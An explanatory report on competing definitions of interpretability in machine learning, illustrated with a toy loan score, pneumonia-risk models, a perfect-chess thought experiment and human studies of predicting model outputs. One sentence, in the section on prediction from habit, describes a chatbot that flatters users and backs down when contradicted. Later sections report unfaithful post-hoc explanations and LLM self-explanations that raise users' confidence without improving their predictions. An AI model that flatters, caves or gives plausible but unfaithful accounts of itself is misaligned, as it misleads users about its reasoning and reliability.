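# What interpretability means in machine learning, and whether a system that outperforms people can be interpretable

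## What do people mean when they call a model interpretable?

In machine learning, interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand a model. That could mean knowing how the model works, what it will do next, or why it gave a particular answer, and researchers have built definitions on each of these. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature, found that papers often called models interpretable without explaining what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. In *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) counted more than 20,000 publications related to the subject in five years, but found little consensus on what interpretability is or how to evaluate it. The disagreement matters most for systems that outperform people, because under one popular definition it is doubtful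 that any such system could be interpretable.

Here, a model is a procedure that turns an input into an output. The 2018 version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes how models are usually built and used. A training algorithm takes a large collection of examples, each an input paired with its output, and produces a model that can predict the output for new inputs. The numbers the algorithm sets inside the model are its parameters. To fully automate a decision, engineers add a rule that acts on the prediction. For example, a spam filter discards any message whose predicted chance of being spam exceeds a threshold.

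Some models have only a few parameters, but a large neural network can have billions. It passes its input through many layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted numbers. People commonly call a model a "black box" when they cannot follow how it works, and Stanford HAI's *What is Interpretability?* uses the term for models that are opaque even to experts. An engineer can have access to every parameter of such a model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

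### A loan score with three features

Suppose a lender trains a model on its old loans and gets this:

score = income in thousands of dollars + 4 × years in current job − 15 × missed payments in the past two years

The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. The three inputs are the model's features, and its parameters are the three weights (1, 4 and −15) plus the cut-off. Dana earns $45,000, has held her job for three years and has missed one payment. Her score is 45 + 12 − 15 = 42, so the lender turns her down.

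This toy example resembles some real models. Lipton reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains credit models with logistic regression, which also adds up weighted features and then converts the total into a probability. FICO gives interpretability as one reason for choosing this method.

### Cause, prediction and plain terms

Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which brought work from philosophy and psychology to AI researchers, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". Miller credits this definition to Biran and Cotton, but the review *Explain To Decide* (2023) quotes them as referring to people's ability to understand a system's "operations". Understanding a system's operations seems to mean understanding the whole system, while understanding the cause of a decision can concern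 just one person's case. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the first kind of understanding global and the second local, and their example of the local kind is the reason a loan application was rejected.

Miller refers readers to Halpern and Pearl's formal account of causation. Informally, a cause is a set of true facts, none of them superfluous, such that the outcome would not have happened had those facts been different. By this definition, Dana's missed payment, her three years in the job and her income were each a separate cause of her rejection. Without the missed payment she would have scored 57, and either five years in the job or an income of $53,000 would have brought her to exactly 50.

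Miller draws on psychology to address this kind of surplus. People who ask why something happened nearly always want to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't say so. If Dana wants to know why the lender refused her and approved a colleague with the same salary and starting date, the missed payment is the answer and the other two facts are irrelevant. She doesn't need the complete causal chain either. Miller remarks that most adults can explain to a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops, without going back to the Big Bang.

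It is less clear how far back she does need to go. The missed payment took 15 points off her score, and the number 15 presumably came from how earlier borrowers with missed payments behaved. Lipton retells a medical case from Caruana and colleagues in which this earlier cause was the important one. A model for predicting death from pneumonia gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The immediate cause of the low score was the asthma entry in the patient's record. That entry lowered the score because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment and so had died less often. A doctor who knew only the immediate cause could have used the model to decide who needed care first, and put asthmatics last. Miller's definition doesn't specify which of the two causes the observer has to understand.

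The second definition is about prediction, and it spread largely through Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. In an edition before the third (2025), the chapter *Interpretability* first gives the definition about causes, which Molnar likes, and then offers another, "the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's result".

Molnar traces the prediction definition to *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016), which calls a method interpretable if a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Molnar's paraphrase leaves out the requirement that the user predict efficiently. The paper also defines interpretability only for its own work, which is about summarising large datasets with typical examples (prototypes) and atypical ones (criticisms).

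They tested the definition on only four people, according to Jitkrittum's (2017) slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* The participants looked at pictures of animals and said which of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox, a new picture belonged to. They got 87.5% right when they could consult prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone and 56% with the raw collection of images. They were fastest with prototypes alone, at 1.04 minutes a question against 1.37 with criticisms added, so the most accurate condition was not the most efficient. Four participants are weak evidence, though, and Jitkrittum included the number of subjects in his list of questions about the paper. The participants were also predicting only which group an image belonged to, which Molnar generalised to "predict what any model will output". That generalisation is natural, and this report has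 to address it because it is the version that could exclude systems better than people from counting as interpretable.

Dana passes the prediction test when she has the loan score's formula, because she can correctly work out in a few seconds what the lender will decide for anyone whose three numbers she knows. She would do worse if she saw only past decisions. Neither wording specifies whether the person can see the weights, use a pencil or take an hour. Predictability also has a drawback for the lender. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the features in FICO's models, by requesting higher credit limits without changing their spending. This raises their score without making them more likely to repay.

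Doshi-Velez and Kim started from Merriam-Webster's entry for "interpret" and called a system interpretable to the extent that it is possible "to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human" what it does. (Been Kim co-authored both papers, which give quite different definitions and appeared within about a year of each other.) This definition makes whoever presents the system responsible for making it understandable. The lender might write to Dana: "Each missed payment costs 15 points, and you were 8 points short." If she understands the letter, the model is interpretable, at least to her. Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", so their definition depends on a term that nobody has precisely defined.

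It also makes interpretability depend on the reader. A loan officer sees "−15" as a penalty, but an applicant who has never come across a weighted sum may mistake it for a typo. Ten years after Lipton's complaint, researchers are still proposing new definitions, and a recent one accepts this dependence. *GFGE* (2026), which attempts to unify methods of explanation, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding" from a model, an event or an account. The paper presents this definition as a working concept rather than a measurement scale.

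### The same word in official guidance

Usage differs again outside research. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework for organisations that build or use AI. Its section *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) distinguishes three terms that researchers tend to use interchangeably. Transparency concerns what happened in the system, explainability how it made a decision, and interpretability why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user. More exactly, NIST ties explainability to the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability to the meaning of its output given what its designers built it to do.

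In NIST's terms, the arithmetic in Dana's case, 45 + 12 − 15, belongs under explainability. Interpretability is her knowing that 42 falls short of the lender's standard for creditworthiness, and why. But Miller equates interpretability with explainability, and Molnar uses the two words interchangeably. Stanford HAI describes interpretability as the degree to which people can understand how a system arrives at its decisions, which NIST would call explainability. A compliance officer using the NIST document and an engineer using the Stanford page could both approve a system as interpretable after checking different things. NIST is revising the framework, so its wording may change.

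### Looking inside, or explaining afterwards

Lipton divides the proposed meanings of interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a decision given afterward and may not describe how the model works at all.

Transparency comes at three levels. The strictest, which Lipton calls simulatability, applies to the model as a whole: a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Dana did this above with two additions and subtractions. Later studies use the word more broadly, for how well people predict a model's outputs by any method. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition confine the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since a minute and a week are only four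 orders of magnitude apart.

Decomposability requires each part of a model, meaning each input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation, as "4 points for each year in the job" does. A lender who replaced income with an elaborate ratio of income to regional averages would lose decomposability, even if the model still had only three weights. Lipton warns against relying too much on the intuitive reading of a weight. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency, so it can't be read as the effect of vaccination alone.

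Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Linear models, such as the loan score, add up weighted features, and mathematicians can prove that training them will settle on a single solution. Lipton saw no such guarantee for modern deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. This kind of transparency may reassure the lender's statisticians, but it doesn't help Dana.

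Lipton rejects ranking whole families of models on this basis, with linear models and decision trees at the understandable end and neural networks at the other. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the last answer. A full tree that is 20 questions deep has 2^20 end points, a little over a million, which is too many for anyone to hold in mind. A small neural network with three inputs, two units in the middle and one output has only eight weights and three offsets, so as a whole it is more transparent than the tree. But following a single applicant through the tree takes only 20 questions, so Lipton suggests that simulatability might split into two kinds, one for the size of the model and one for the work involved in a single prediction. The tree is also more decomposable, because "Is income above $40,000?" is plain English, while the two middle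 units of the network may not correspond to anything people have a word for.

Lipton points out that human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency. A loan officer who refuses Dana can't show how their brain reached the decision, but they can give reasons for it, which is post-hoc explanation. Software can provide this as a sentence of text, a picture of what the model has learned, a simple model that imitates the complicated one for cases close to the one being explained, or a few similar past cases ("these five applicants looked like you, and four defaulted"). These methods are attractive because they work on an opaque model without reducing its accuracy.

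A post-hoc explanation can be convincing but wrong. Lipton describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second model puts the strategy into words. The researchers trained the second model to match explanations that human players had given, so its sentences may sound right whether or not they describe how the first model chose. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. If the lender's letter blamed Dana's lack of savings, anyone with the formula could see that the letter was false, because the formula doesn't include savings, but no one can make that check with a black box.

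### The same score with 3,000 features

Suppose the lender buys more data and builds a new model with 3,000 features, each with its own weight. It is mathematically the same kind of model as before, because it still adds everything up and compares the total with a cut-off. Suppose also that Dana is again 8 points short.

At ten seconds a feature, working out her score by hand takes eight hours and twenty minutes, so the model isn't simulatable by most people's idea of a reasonable time. Whether it meets the prediction definition depends on the wording. It fails under the 2016 wording, because nobody would call a full working day efficient. It passes under Molnar's paraphrase, because a clerk who makes no mistakes in 3,000 multiplications does "consistently predict the model's result".

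The cause definition has a different problem. With three features, any one of Dana's facts could have changed the decision, but with 3,000 it may be that no single one could. If each feature can raise her total by at most half a point, it takes 16 changes to make up the 8 points, and any 16 will do. Each of the roughly 2 × 10^42 possible sets of 16 is then a cause of her rejection in the Halpern and Pearl sense. A contrast with one approved applicant would narrow this down, but only if the two of them differed in few enough respects.

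The lender can still write Dana a letter naming the four features that hurt her most, and she can still understand it, so the model does well under Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. *Explain To Decide* relays a distinction between an explanation that people can understand and one that is complete. The list of 3,000 weights is complete but almost useless to Dana. The letter is useful to her but incomplete, and the definition does not specify how much it may leave out. The model's interpretability in NIST's sense has barely changed, because a total below the cut-off still means what it meant before.

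The model can still meet Lipton's other two levels. It is decomposable if every feature has a plain meaning, which is doubtful in a purchased dataset of 3,000 columns. It is algorithmically transparent if the lender has enough loan records to determine that many weights. Lipton adds that linear models often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as deep networks, which can work from nearly raw data. A lender who insists on a linear model for interpretability may therefore end up with one whose training procedure is well understood but whose inputs no one can explain.

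So if a regulator required lenders to use "interpretable" models without defining the term, it would be unclear whether this lender could keep its score or had to scrap it. Lipton argues that anyone who calls a model interpretable should first choose a specific definition, then show that the model meets it. He also notes that some arguments against black boxes appear to rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks. That concern is most serious for the prediction definition.

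## Can someone predict a model without understanding it, or understand it without predicting it?

With Dana's three-feature loan score, understanding the cause of a decision and predicting the decision are almost the same skill, because anyone who knows the formula can do both. If that were true of every model, it wouldn't matter much which definition people chose, and nobody could understand a system whose choices nobody could predict. Philosophers of science argued for decades over a closely related claim about explaining and predicting natural events, and many of their examples carry over to models.

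Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, made the best-known case for the claim. On their account, an explanation is an argument. Its premises state general laws and particular conditions, and a description of the event has to follow logically from them. One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment before it rises, because the glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room inside. Both the drop and the rise follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer and the water.

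Anyone who has an explanation's premises before the event can use the same argument to predict it. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether the argument comes before or after the event. They also held that an explanation is fully adequate only if it could have been used to predict the event. By that standard, "the car turned over because a tyre burst" is incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

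Dana's refusal fits this pattern. The formula and the cut-off serve as the laws, her three numbers are the conditions, and the refusal follows from them. The lender's letter about the 3,000-feature score does not fit, because nobody could tell from the four features it lists whether she was above or below the cut-off. If Hempel and Oppenheim are right, prediction is the proper test of whether someone has an explanation, and the two definitions should agree about every model.

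### Barometers and habits

Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, a history of the debate that followed, separates the claim into two parts. The first is that every explanation could have served as a prediction, and the second is that every prediction could serve as an explanation. By 1965 Hempel himself regarded the second as an open question.

The barometer is a standard example of prediction without explanation. Suppose it is a law that a storm always follows a sharp drop in a working barometer's reading. Then the drop and the law together imply a storm, as Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation, but nobody thinks that the barometer explains the storm, because atmospheric conditions cause both. Similarly, long before Newton, sailors could tell from the position and phase of the moon when the tide would rise, but they had no explanation for it.

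Someone can predict a model's results from a side effect without understanding the model. Suppose that whenever a total is below 50, the lender's software drafts a refusal letter, which freezes the web page for three seconds before the decision appears. A broker who has noticed the freeze can predict every refusal without knowing that income affects the decision. Under Molnar's wording, "consistently predict the model's result", the score is fully interpretable to this broker. The obvious fix is to require people to predict from the model's input, as researchers do when they test this ability.

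People can also predict from habit. Salmon imagines trying many figs from one tree and finding them all tasteless. When a friend picks another, he warns that it will be tasteless too. He considers this a respectable, if low-level, prediction, although it involves no law and no idea of what is wrong with the tree. Similarly, a regular user of a chatbot may learn that it opens with a compliment and backs down when contradicted. The user may predict this correctly nearly every time without knowing why it happens.

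Predictions based on habit tend to fail when the cases change. Suppose the broker has learned that the lender refuses everyone who works at a certain warehouse. The warehouse opened a year ago and pays about $35,000, so a typical worker there scores 35 + 4 = 39. But the formula doesn't include the employer, so a manager there who earns $60,000 would score 64 and get the loan.

A supporter of the prediction definition can reply that the broker never predicted *consistently*, and that someone who got every possible applicant right would need to know the formula or something equivalent to it. That seems correct for a model with three features, but it is less convincing for a system that takes in text or images, because nobody can check every possible input. For such a system, "consistently" in practice means "on the cases we tried", and habit may be enough to predict those.

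### The asthma rule

The pneumonia model that Lipton discusses is a harder case, because the people who worked on it could read the rule itself. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tested ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk.

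Another method in the project produced plain rules, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk of dying. This pattern arose because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they received aggressive treatment.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix that, but they didn't know what else the networks might have learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might recommend sending them home. So the researchers went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight, which they could change from negative to positive.

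Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a type of model that is both accurate and readable. Each feature has a graph that converts the patient's value into points of risk, and ten more graphs do the same for pairs of features. To reproduce a prediction, a doctor looks the patient up on all 56 graphs, adds the points to a baseline and converts the total into a probability of death. A total of 0 means 50%, and −2.2 means about 10%. At ten seconds a graph, the lookups take a little over nine minutes. The asthma graph again shows a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma.

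This model does well under the prediction definition. It seems to do well under the cause definition too, since a doctor who wonders why an asthmatic patient got a low score can check the asthma graph to see how much asthma lowered it. But the graph doesn't show why asthmatics die less often, and studying the rest of the model wouldn't reveal the reason either, because none of the 46 features records whether a patient went to intensive care.

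The "cause" of an output can mean why the model gave it or why the world shows the pattern the model learned. Miller's definition is about the cause of a decision, which most naturally means the first. Caruana and colleagues could fully explain why their model gave its outputs, but they had to guess why the patients showed the patterns it had learned. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The predicted risk jumped at age 67, possibly because people who had recently retired had different activity levels or health insurance. It jumped again at 86, either because doctors treat the very old differently or because of a quirk in the model. On the heart-rate graph, the risk was the same from 40 to 120 beats a minute. The researchers found that the dataset had no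 patients in that range, apparently because whoever compiled it had entered normal heart rates as 0.

Which question matters depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions. An insurer needs to know how many asthmatics will die under current practice, while a hospital needs to know what would happen if it sent them home. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that asthmatics have less risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively", so a hospital that sent them home would have withdrawn the care that made the pattern true. Predicting the model's output would not have prevented that mistake. The researchers were helped by being able to read the rule and knowing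 enough medicine to distrust it.

With a neural network, even the question about the model is hard to answer. According to Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, this is partly because programmers often can't tell which features of the world each part of the network tracks. Fleisher borrows the term "link uncertainty" for this problem. The asthma graph has no link uncertainty because it is labelled "asthma". Fleisher adds that removing link uncertainty might not help much with a deep network, since the features it tracks may be so complicated that they look arbitrary to people.

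### A perfect chess player in one paragraph

The standard philosophical example of understanding something without being able to predict it is again a medical one. Paresis is a late form of syphilis, and only people with untreated syphilis develop it, so untreated syphilis explains why a patient has paresis. But only about 25% of people with untreated latent syphilis develop paresis, so the best prediction for any one of them is that they won't. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon (1971) rejected the principle behind Hempel's view, which is that explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected.

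Chance also limits how well people can predict some models. Language models often choose each word partly at random, so someone who knew the exact probabilities could still guess the next word wrong.

Salmon thinks that where chance plays no part, any explanation could also have served as a prediction. The premises entail a description of the event, so anyone who had them in time could have predicted it. But this assumes that they can carry out the deduction, which is a very large assumption in chess.

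*An Analogy for Interpretability*, an online essay, describes a program that plays perfect chess. The program lists every possible first move, every reply, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Then it works backwards from those endings, marking each position with the best result that the player to move can force. Once it has marked the starting position, it always plays a move that leads to the best result available to it. If several moves tie, it picks the first alphabetically.

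That paragraph fully describes how the program chooses its moves, but nobody can work out what they would be. White has 20 possible first moves. The first two moves (one by each side) can be played in 400 ways, and the first three in 8,902. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, relays the mathematician Claude Shannon's early estimate that the program would have to calculate 10^120 variations from the starting position. At one variation per microsecond, Shannon wrote, it would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. (The division gives about 3 × 10^106 years.) Hsu estimates that modern hardware is about 10^8 times faster, which makes no practical difference.

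Much smaller programs also surprised people who understood them. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He said this was largely because he didn't do enough calculation, or did it in a hurry. Turing understood computers as well as anyone alive, so ignorance of how they worked is unlikely to explain his surprise.

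It is debatable whether a person who has read the description understands the chess program. *An Analogy for Interpretability* first calls the program "perfectly interpretable", then suggests that it wins because of its gigantic table of positions, which nobody could memorize. On this view, people feel they have fully interpreted something when they know both the rule and the examples and can see how the two connect.

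The same program would play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a patient person could trace any of its moves. The method is the same on an 8×8 board as on a 3×3 one, so it would be odd to say that this person stops understanding the program on the larger board. They could still carry it out with pen, paper and unlimited time, which is roughly what a weaker notion called theory simulatability requires. But they would no longer know the reason for a particular move. If someone asked why the program moved its knight, they could answer only that no other move had a better guaranteed result, and they would give that answer for any move it made.

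In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this person has a global understanding of the program but almost no local understanding of its decisions. The chess program is a good example of knowing how a model works without being able to predict it. It is weaker evidence that someone can understand the cause of a decision without being able to predict that decision, and Miller's definition is about decisions.

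### What-if questions and rough predictions

The philosopher James Woodward's account of explanation gives a way to sort these cases. He holds that explaining something means answering what-if questions about it, such as what would have happened if a condition had been different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* similarly describes understanding as knowledge of what depends on what, which lets people infer the consequences of changing something.

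The barometer fails this test, because the storm would have come even if someone had jammed the needle. The frozen web page also fails, because a faster website wouldn't get anyone a loan. Dana passes, because she can work out that she would have scored 57 without the missed payment. The doctor with the pneumonia model passes only in part, because they can tell what the model would output if the patient's record didn't mention asthma, but not what would happen to the patient without intensive care.

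Woodward's view supports the cause definition, because even when a correlation predicts well, people can't tell from it what would follow from a change. The cause definition still involves prediction. To answer "What would my score have been without the missed payment?", Dana has to predict the model's output for a changed input, but not for every input.

Anyone who followed the description of the chess program can explain a good deal about the program, but very little about any one move. They can say that if a programmer made it stop searching after three moves, it could fall into traps that take longer than three moves to work. They can also say that a different rule for breaking ties might change its moves but not its results. But nobody can say what it would have played if Black's rook had been one square to the left.

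The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks rely more on prediction, but they don't require much precision. Their criterion, as Krenn and colleagues state it, is that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, "without performing exact calculations". In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt describes understanding a phenomenon as the ability to use a theory to generate predictions about it. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that people who understand a phenomenon this way can predict what would happen in counterfactual scenarios, which brings the view close to Woodward's.

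Receiving correct predictions is not enough to meet the criterion. Krenn and colleagues imagine an oracle that always predicts experimental results correctly, and argue that scientists would not be satisfied with it because they would also want to understand how it reached its answers. They put AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, in the same category, at least as it was when they wrote.

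De Regt and Dieks wrote about how scientists understand nature. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* draws on their work to examine whether neural networks help people understand the things the networks model, which is again a question about the world. To apply the criterion to interpretability, we have to treat the model as the phenomenon and a person's account of it as the theory.

Used this way, the criterion supports a relaxed version of the prediction definition. The lender's 3,000-feature score passes, because a loan officer can see from the weights which changes would help an applicant, without doing eight hours of arithmetic. The chess program passes too, because someone who understands it can tell that it will never lose from a position it could have drawn. They may also notice that the program marks all wins as equal, so it might pass up an immediate checkmate and win forty moves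 later.

A false account can also provide understanding on de Regt's view, because he does not treat truth as the crucial condition. According to a review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he even accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it. The reviewer objects that just-so stories also appear to meet de Regt's conditions.

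The same problem arises with explanations of models. If people with higher incomes also tend to save more, applicants who believed the false letter blaming Dana's lack of savings would predict the lender's decisions fairly well. Fleisher argues that an explanation of a model needn't match it perfectly, because scientists learn a lot from idealised models that misdescribe their subject. But if Dana believed the letter and spent a year building up her savings, those savings would not raise her score.

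## How do researchers test whether people can predict a model?

To measure how well people can predict a model, researchers give them a series of cases, ask them to guess the model's output for each, and count how many guesses match. Doshi-Velez and Kim outlined two tests of this kind, and most later studies use a version of one of them.

In forward simulation, a person sees an input, usually with some explanation of the model, and predicts the model's output. The prediction is correct if it matches that output, even when the model is wrong. For example, if the lender's software mistakenly refuses a loan to a millionaire, the correct prediction is "refuse".

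Counterfactual simulation starts with a case the model has already decided. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested showing people the input, the output and an explanation, then asking what they would change in the input to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the input themselves and asked people to predict the new output, because that is easier on a large scale. Later studies have mostly done the same. A participant might learn that the lender refused Dana, read its letter to her, and then predict what it would have decided if she had been in her job for five years.

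Accuracy alone doesn't tell researchers whether the explanation helped, since people may predict just as well without it. So they often report a difference:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose a loan officer predicts the 3,000-feature score's decisions on 40 applicants and gets 26 right, which is 65%. She then reads the lender's letters to some other applicants, predicts the same 40 again and gets 31 right, or 77.5%. The gain is 12.5 percentage points. It would be negative if the letters had misled her into getting fewer right.

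In Hase and Bansal's forward test, a participant studies 16 examples, each with its correct label and the model's prediction, then predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. The participant then studies the same 16 examples with an explanation beside each, and predicts the model's output for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, the participant sees up to 32 inputs, each with the model's prediction and an altered version of the input. The participant predicts the model's output for each altered version, first without explanations of the original predictions and then with them.

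Some of the gain could come from practice, because everyone does the round without explanations first. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, and avoid it in their own study by testing each condition on different people.

### Apartments, incomes and film reviews

An early large study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), varied how much of the model people could see. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on apartment prices. The first had 1,250 participants and used a weighted sum like Dana's loan score. Some people saw a version with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others saw one with eight. Within each group, half could see the weights and half saw only the model's output. The researchers chose apartments for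 which the two versions nearly always gave the same price, to the nearest $100,000, so that only the presentation differed.

After practicing on ten apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who could see two weights made the smallest errors, while those who could see eight made larger errors than even people who saw none. The researchers hadn't planned to compare the eight-weight and no-weight groups, but they found the same difference when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and lower apartment prices.

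Seeing the weights didn't help people catch the model's mistakes either. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who couldn't. The difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment when participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, which suggests that the weights had distracted people from noticing this.

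Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped 32 undergraduates predict the outputs of two neural networks. The students completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers. One network classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Without explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes.

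Few of the explanations clearly helped. A method called LIME, which imitates the model near a particular case with a simple weighted sum, raised the students' accuracy by 11 points on the income data. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test instead, explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy by 9.5 points in counterfactual tests. Only these two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one such result at the threshold the researchers used. The students' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones would help them predict the model.

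In one of the failures, the network judged this sentence positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." One method explained the judgement with the single word "bittersweet". The altered sentence began "A teary film", so the explanation no longer applied, and students could not use it to predict that the network would change its answer to negative.

Language models can explain themselves in sentences, which seem easier to apply to new cases. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, people should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested such expectations on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models made by OpenAI. They collected the models' answers and explanations for yes-or-no questions, used language models to write ten related questions for each explanation, and asked people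 what the explanation implied about the answers. Their measure was precision:

precision = predictions that match the model's answer ÷ related questions on which people made a prediction

Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. GPT-4 once answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork, but then said that pork belly was not hard to find there. How plausible people found an explanation was almost uncorrelated with its precision.

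These percentages look better than they are because people skipped any question that the explanation didn't settle, roughly four in ten. Chen and colleagues also never asked people to predict without the explanations, so nobody can calculate how much the explanations helped.

### What if the Oscars were shaped like bowling pins?

Hong and Roth (2026) added the missing comparison in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Like Chen and colleagues, they took their questions from StrategyQA, a dataset of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that require some unstated reasoning, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

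They also varied how they produced the follow-up questions. Three language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3) each wrote one set, and four more sets came from specific kinds of edit:

- Replacing a key term, as when "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car.
- Changing the strength of a word, as when "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- Adding background facts to the question.
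- Reversing an assumption. For example, the model has said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley. Would it say so if someone had modified them to the size, shape and weight of bowling pins?

The human study had 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models frequently. It covered 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each. In the first phase, participants saw the starting question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote a short reason. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. They had to predict yes or no every time, even if they were guessing.

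| Follow-up question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Strength of a word changed | 82% | 84% |
| Assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was 2 percentage points. Each row covers 100 questions, so even the largest improvement was only six more correct answers. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations consistently improve people's accuracy, which seems too strong because accuracy fell in one row and didn't change in another. They acknowledge that the study was too small to detect small effects reliably.

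People's average confidence rose considerably, from 3.21 to 4.38, after they read GPT-4's explanations, but they were hardly any better at predicting the model. Some explanations misled them. After reading one that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a participant reasoned that the model would classify police officers as being in danger, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

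Hong and Roth also gave the test to two language models acting as judges. The mean gain was about 0.30 for the weaker judge (GPT-3.5) and 0.15 for the stronger one (GPT-4.1). These figures are not comparable with the human 0.02, because the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer. In one condition, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, mainly because it attempted 91% of the questions instead of 57%. On the questions it attempted, its accuracy rose only from 84% to 88%.

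### Leaks and anchors

An explanation can reveal the output that people are asked to predict. LIME explanations, for instance, include the model's output, so someone who sees the explanation with the input can copy the answer. Dana's letter would have the same flaw in a test of prediction, because "you were 8 points short" shows that the lender refused her. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on inputs other than the ones they explained, and Colin and colleagues removed the explanations before testing.

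Counterfactual tests avoid that leak but give people another clue, the model's answer to the original question. People can anchor on that answer and predict it again for the follow-up question. Several of Hong and Roth's participants said they did this when the follow-up was close to the original.

Anchoring on the model's earlier answer may account for much of the pattern in the table. Across the full dataset, the models changed their answers on 35–40% of follow-ups that added facts, replaced terms or altered word strength, so someone who always predicted the same answer as before would have been right 60–65% of the time. On the other four kinds of follow-up, the models changed their answers 50–53% of the time, and the same person would have been right 47–50% of the time. Before seeing explanations, participants averaged 78% on the first three kinds and 49% on the other four.

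Results can vary widely with the questions a researcher chooses. The same people predicting the same model scored 36% on reversed assumptions and 82% on changes to the strength of a word. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work, and say a model's users and developers should decide which questions matter to them. A lender might care most about small changes to a typical application, while a regulator might want to know about unusual applicants.

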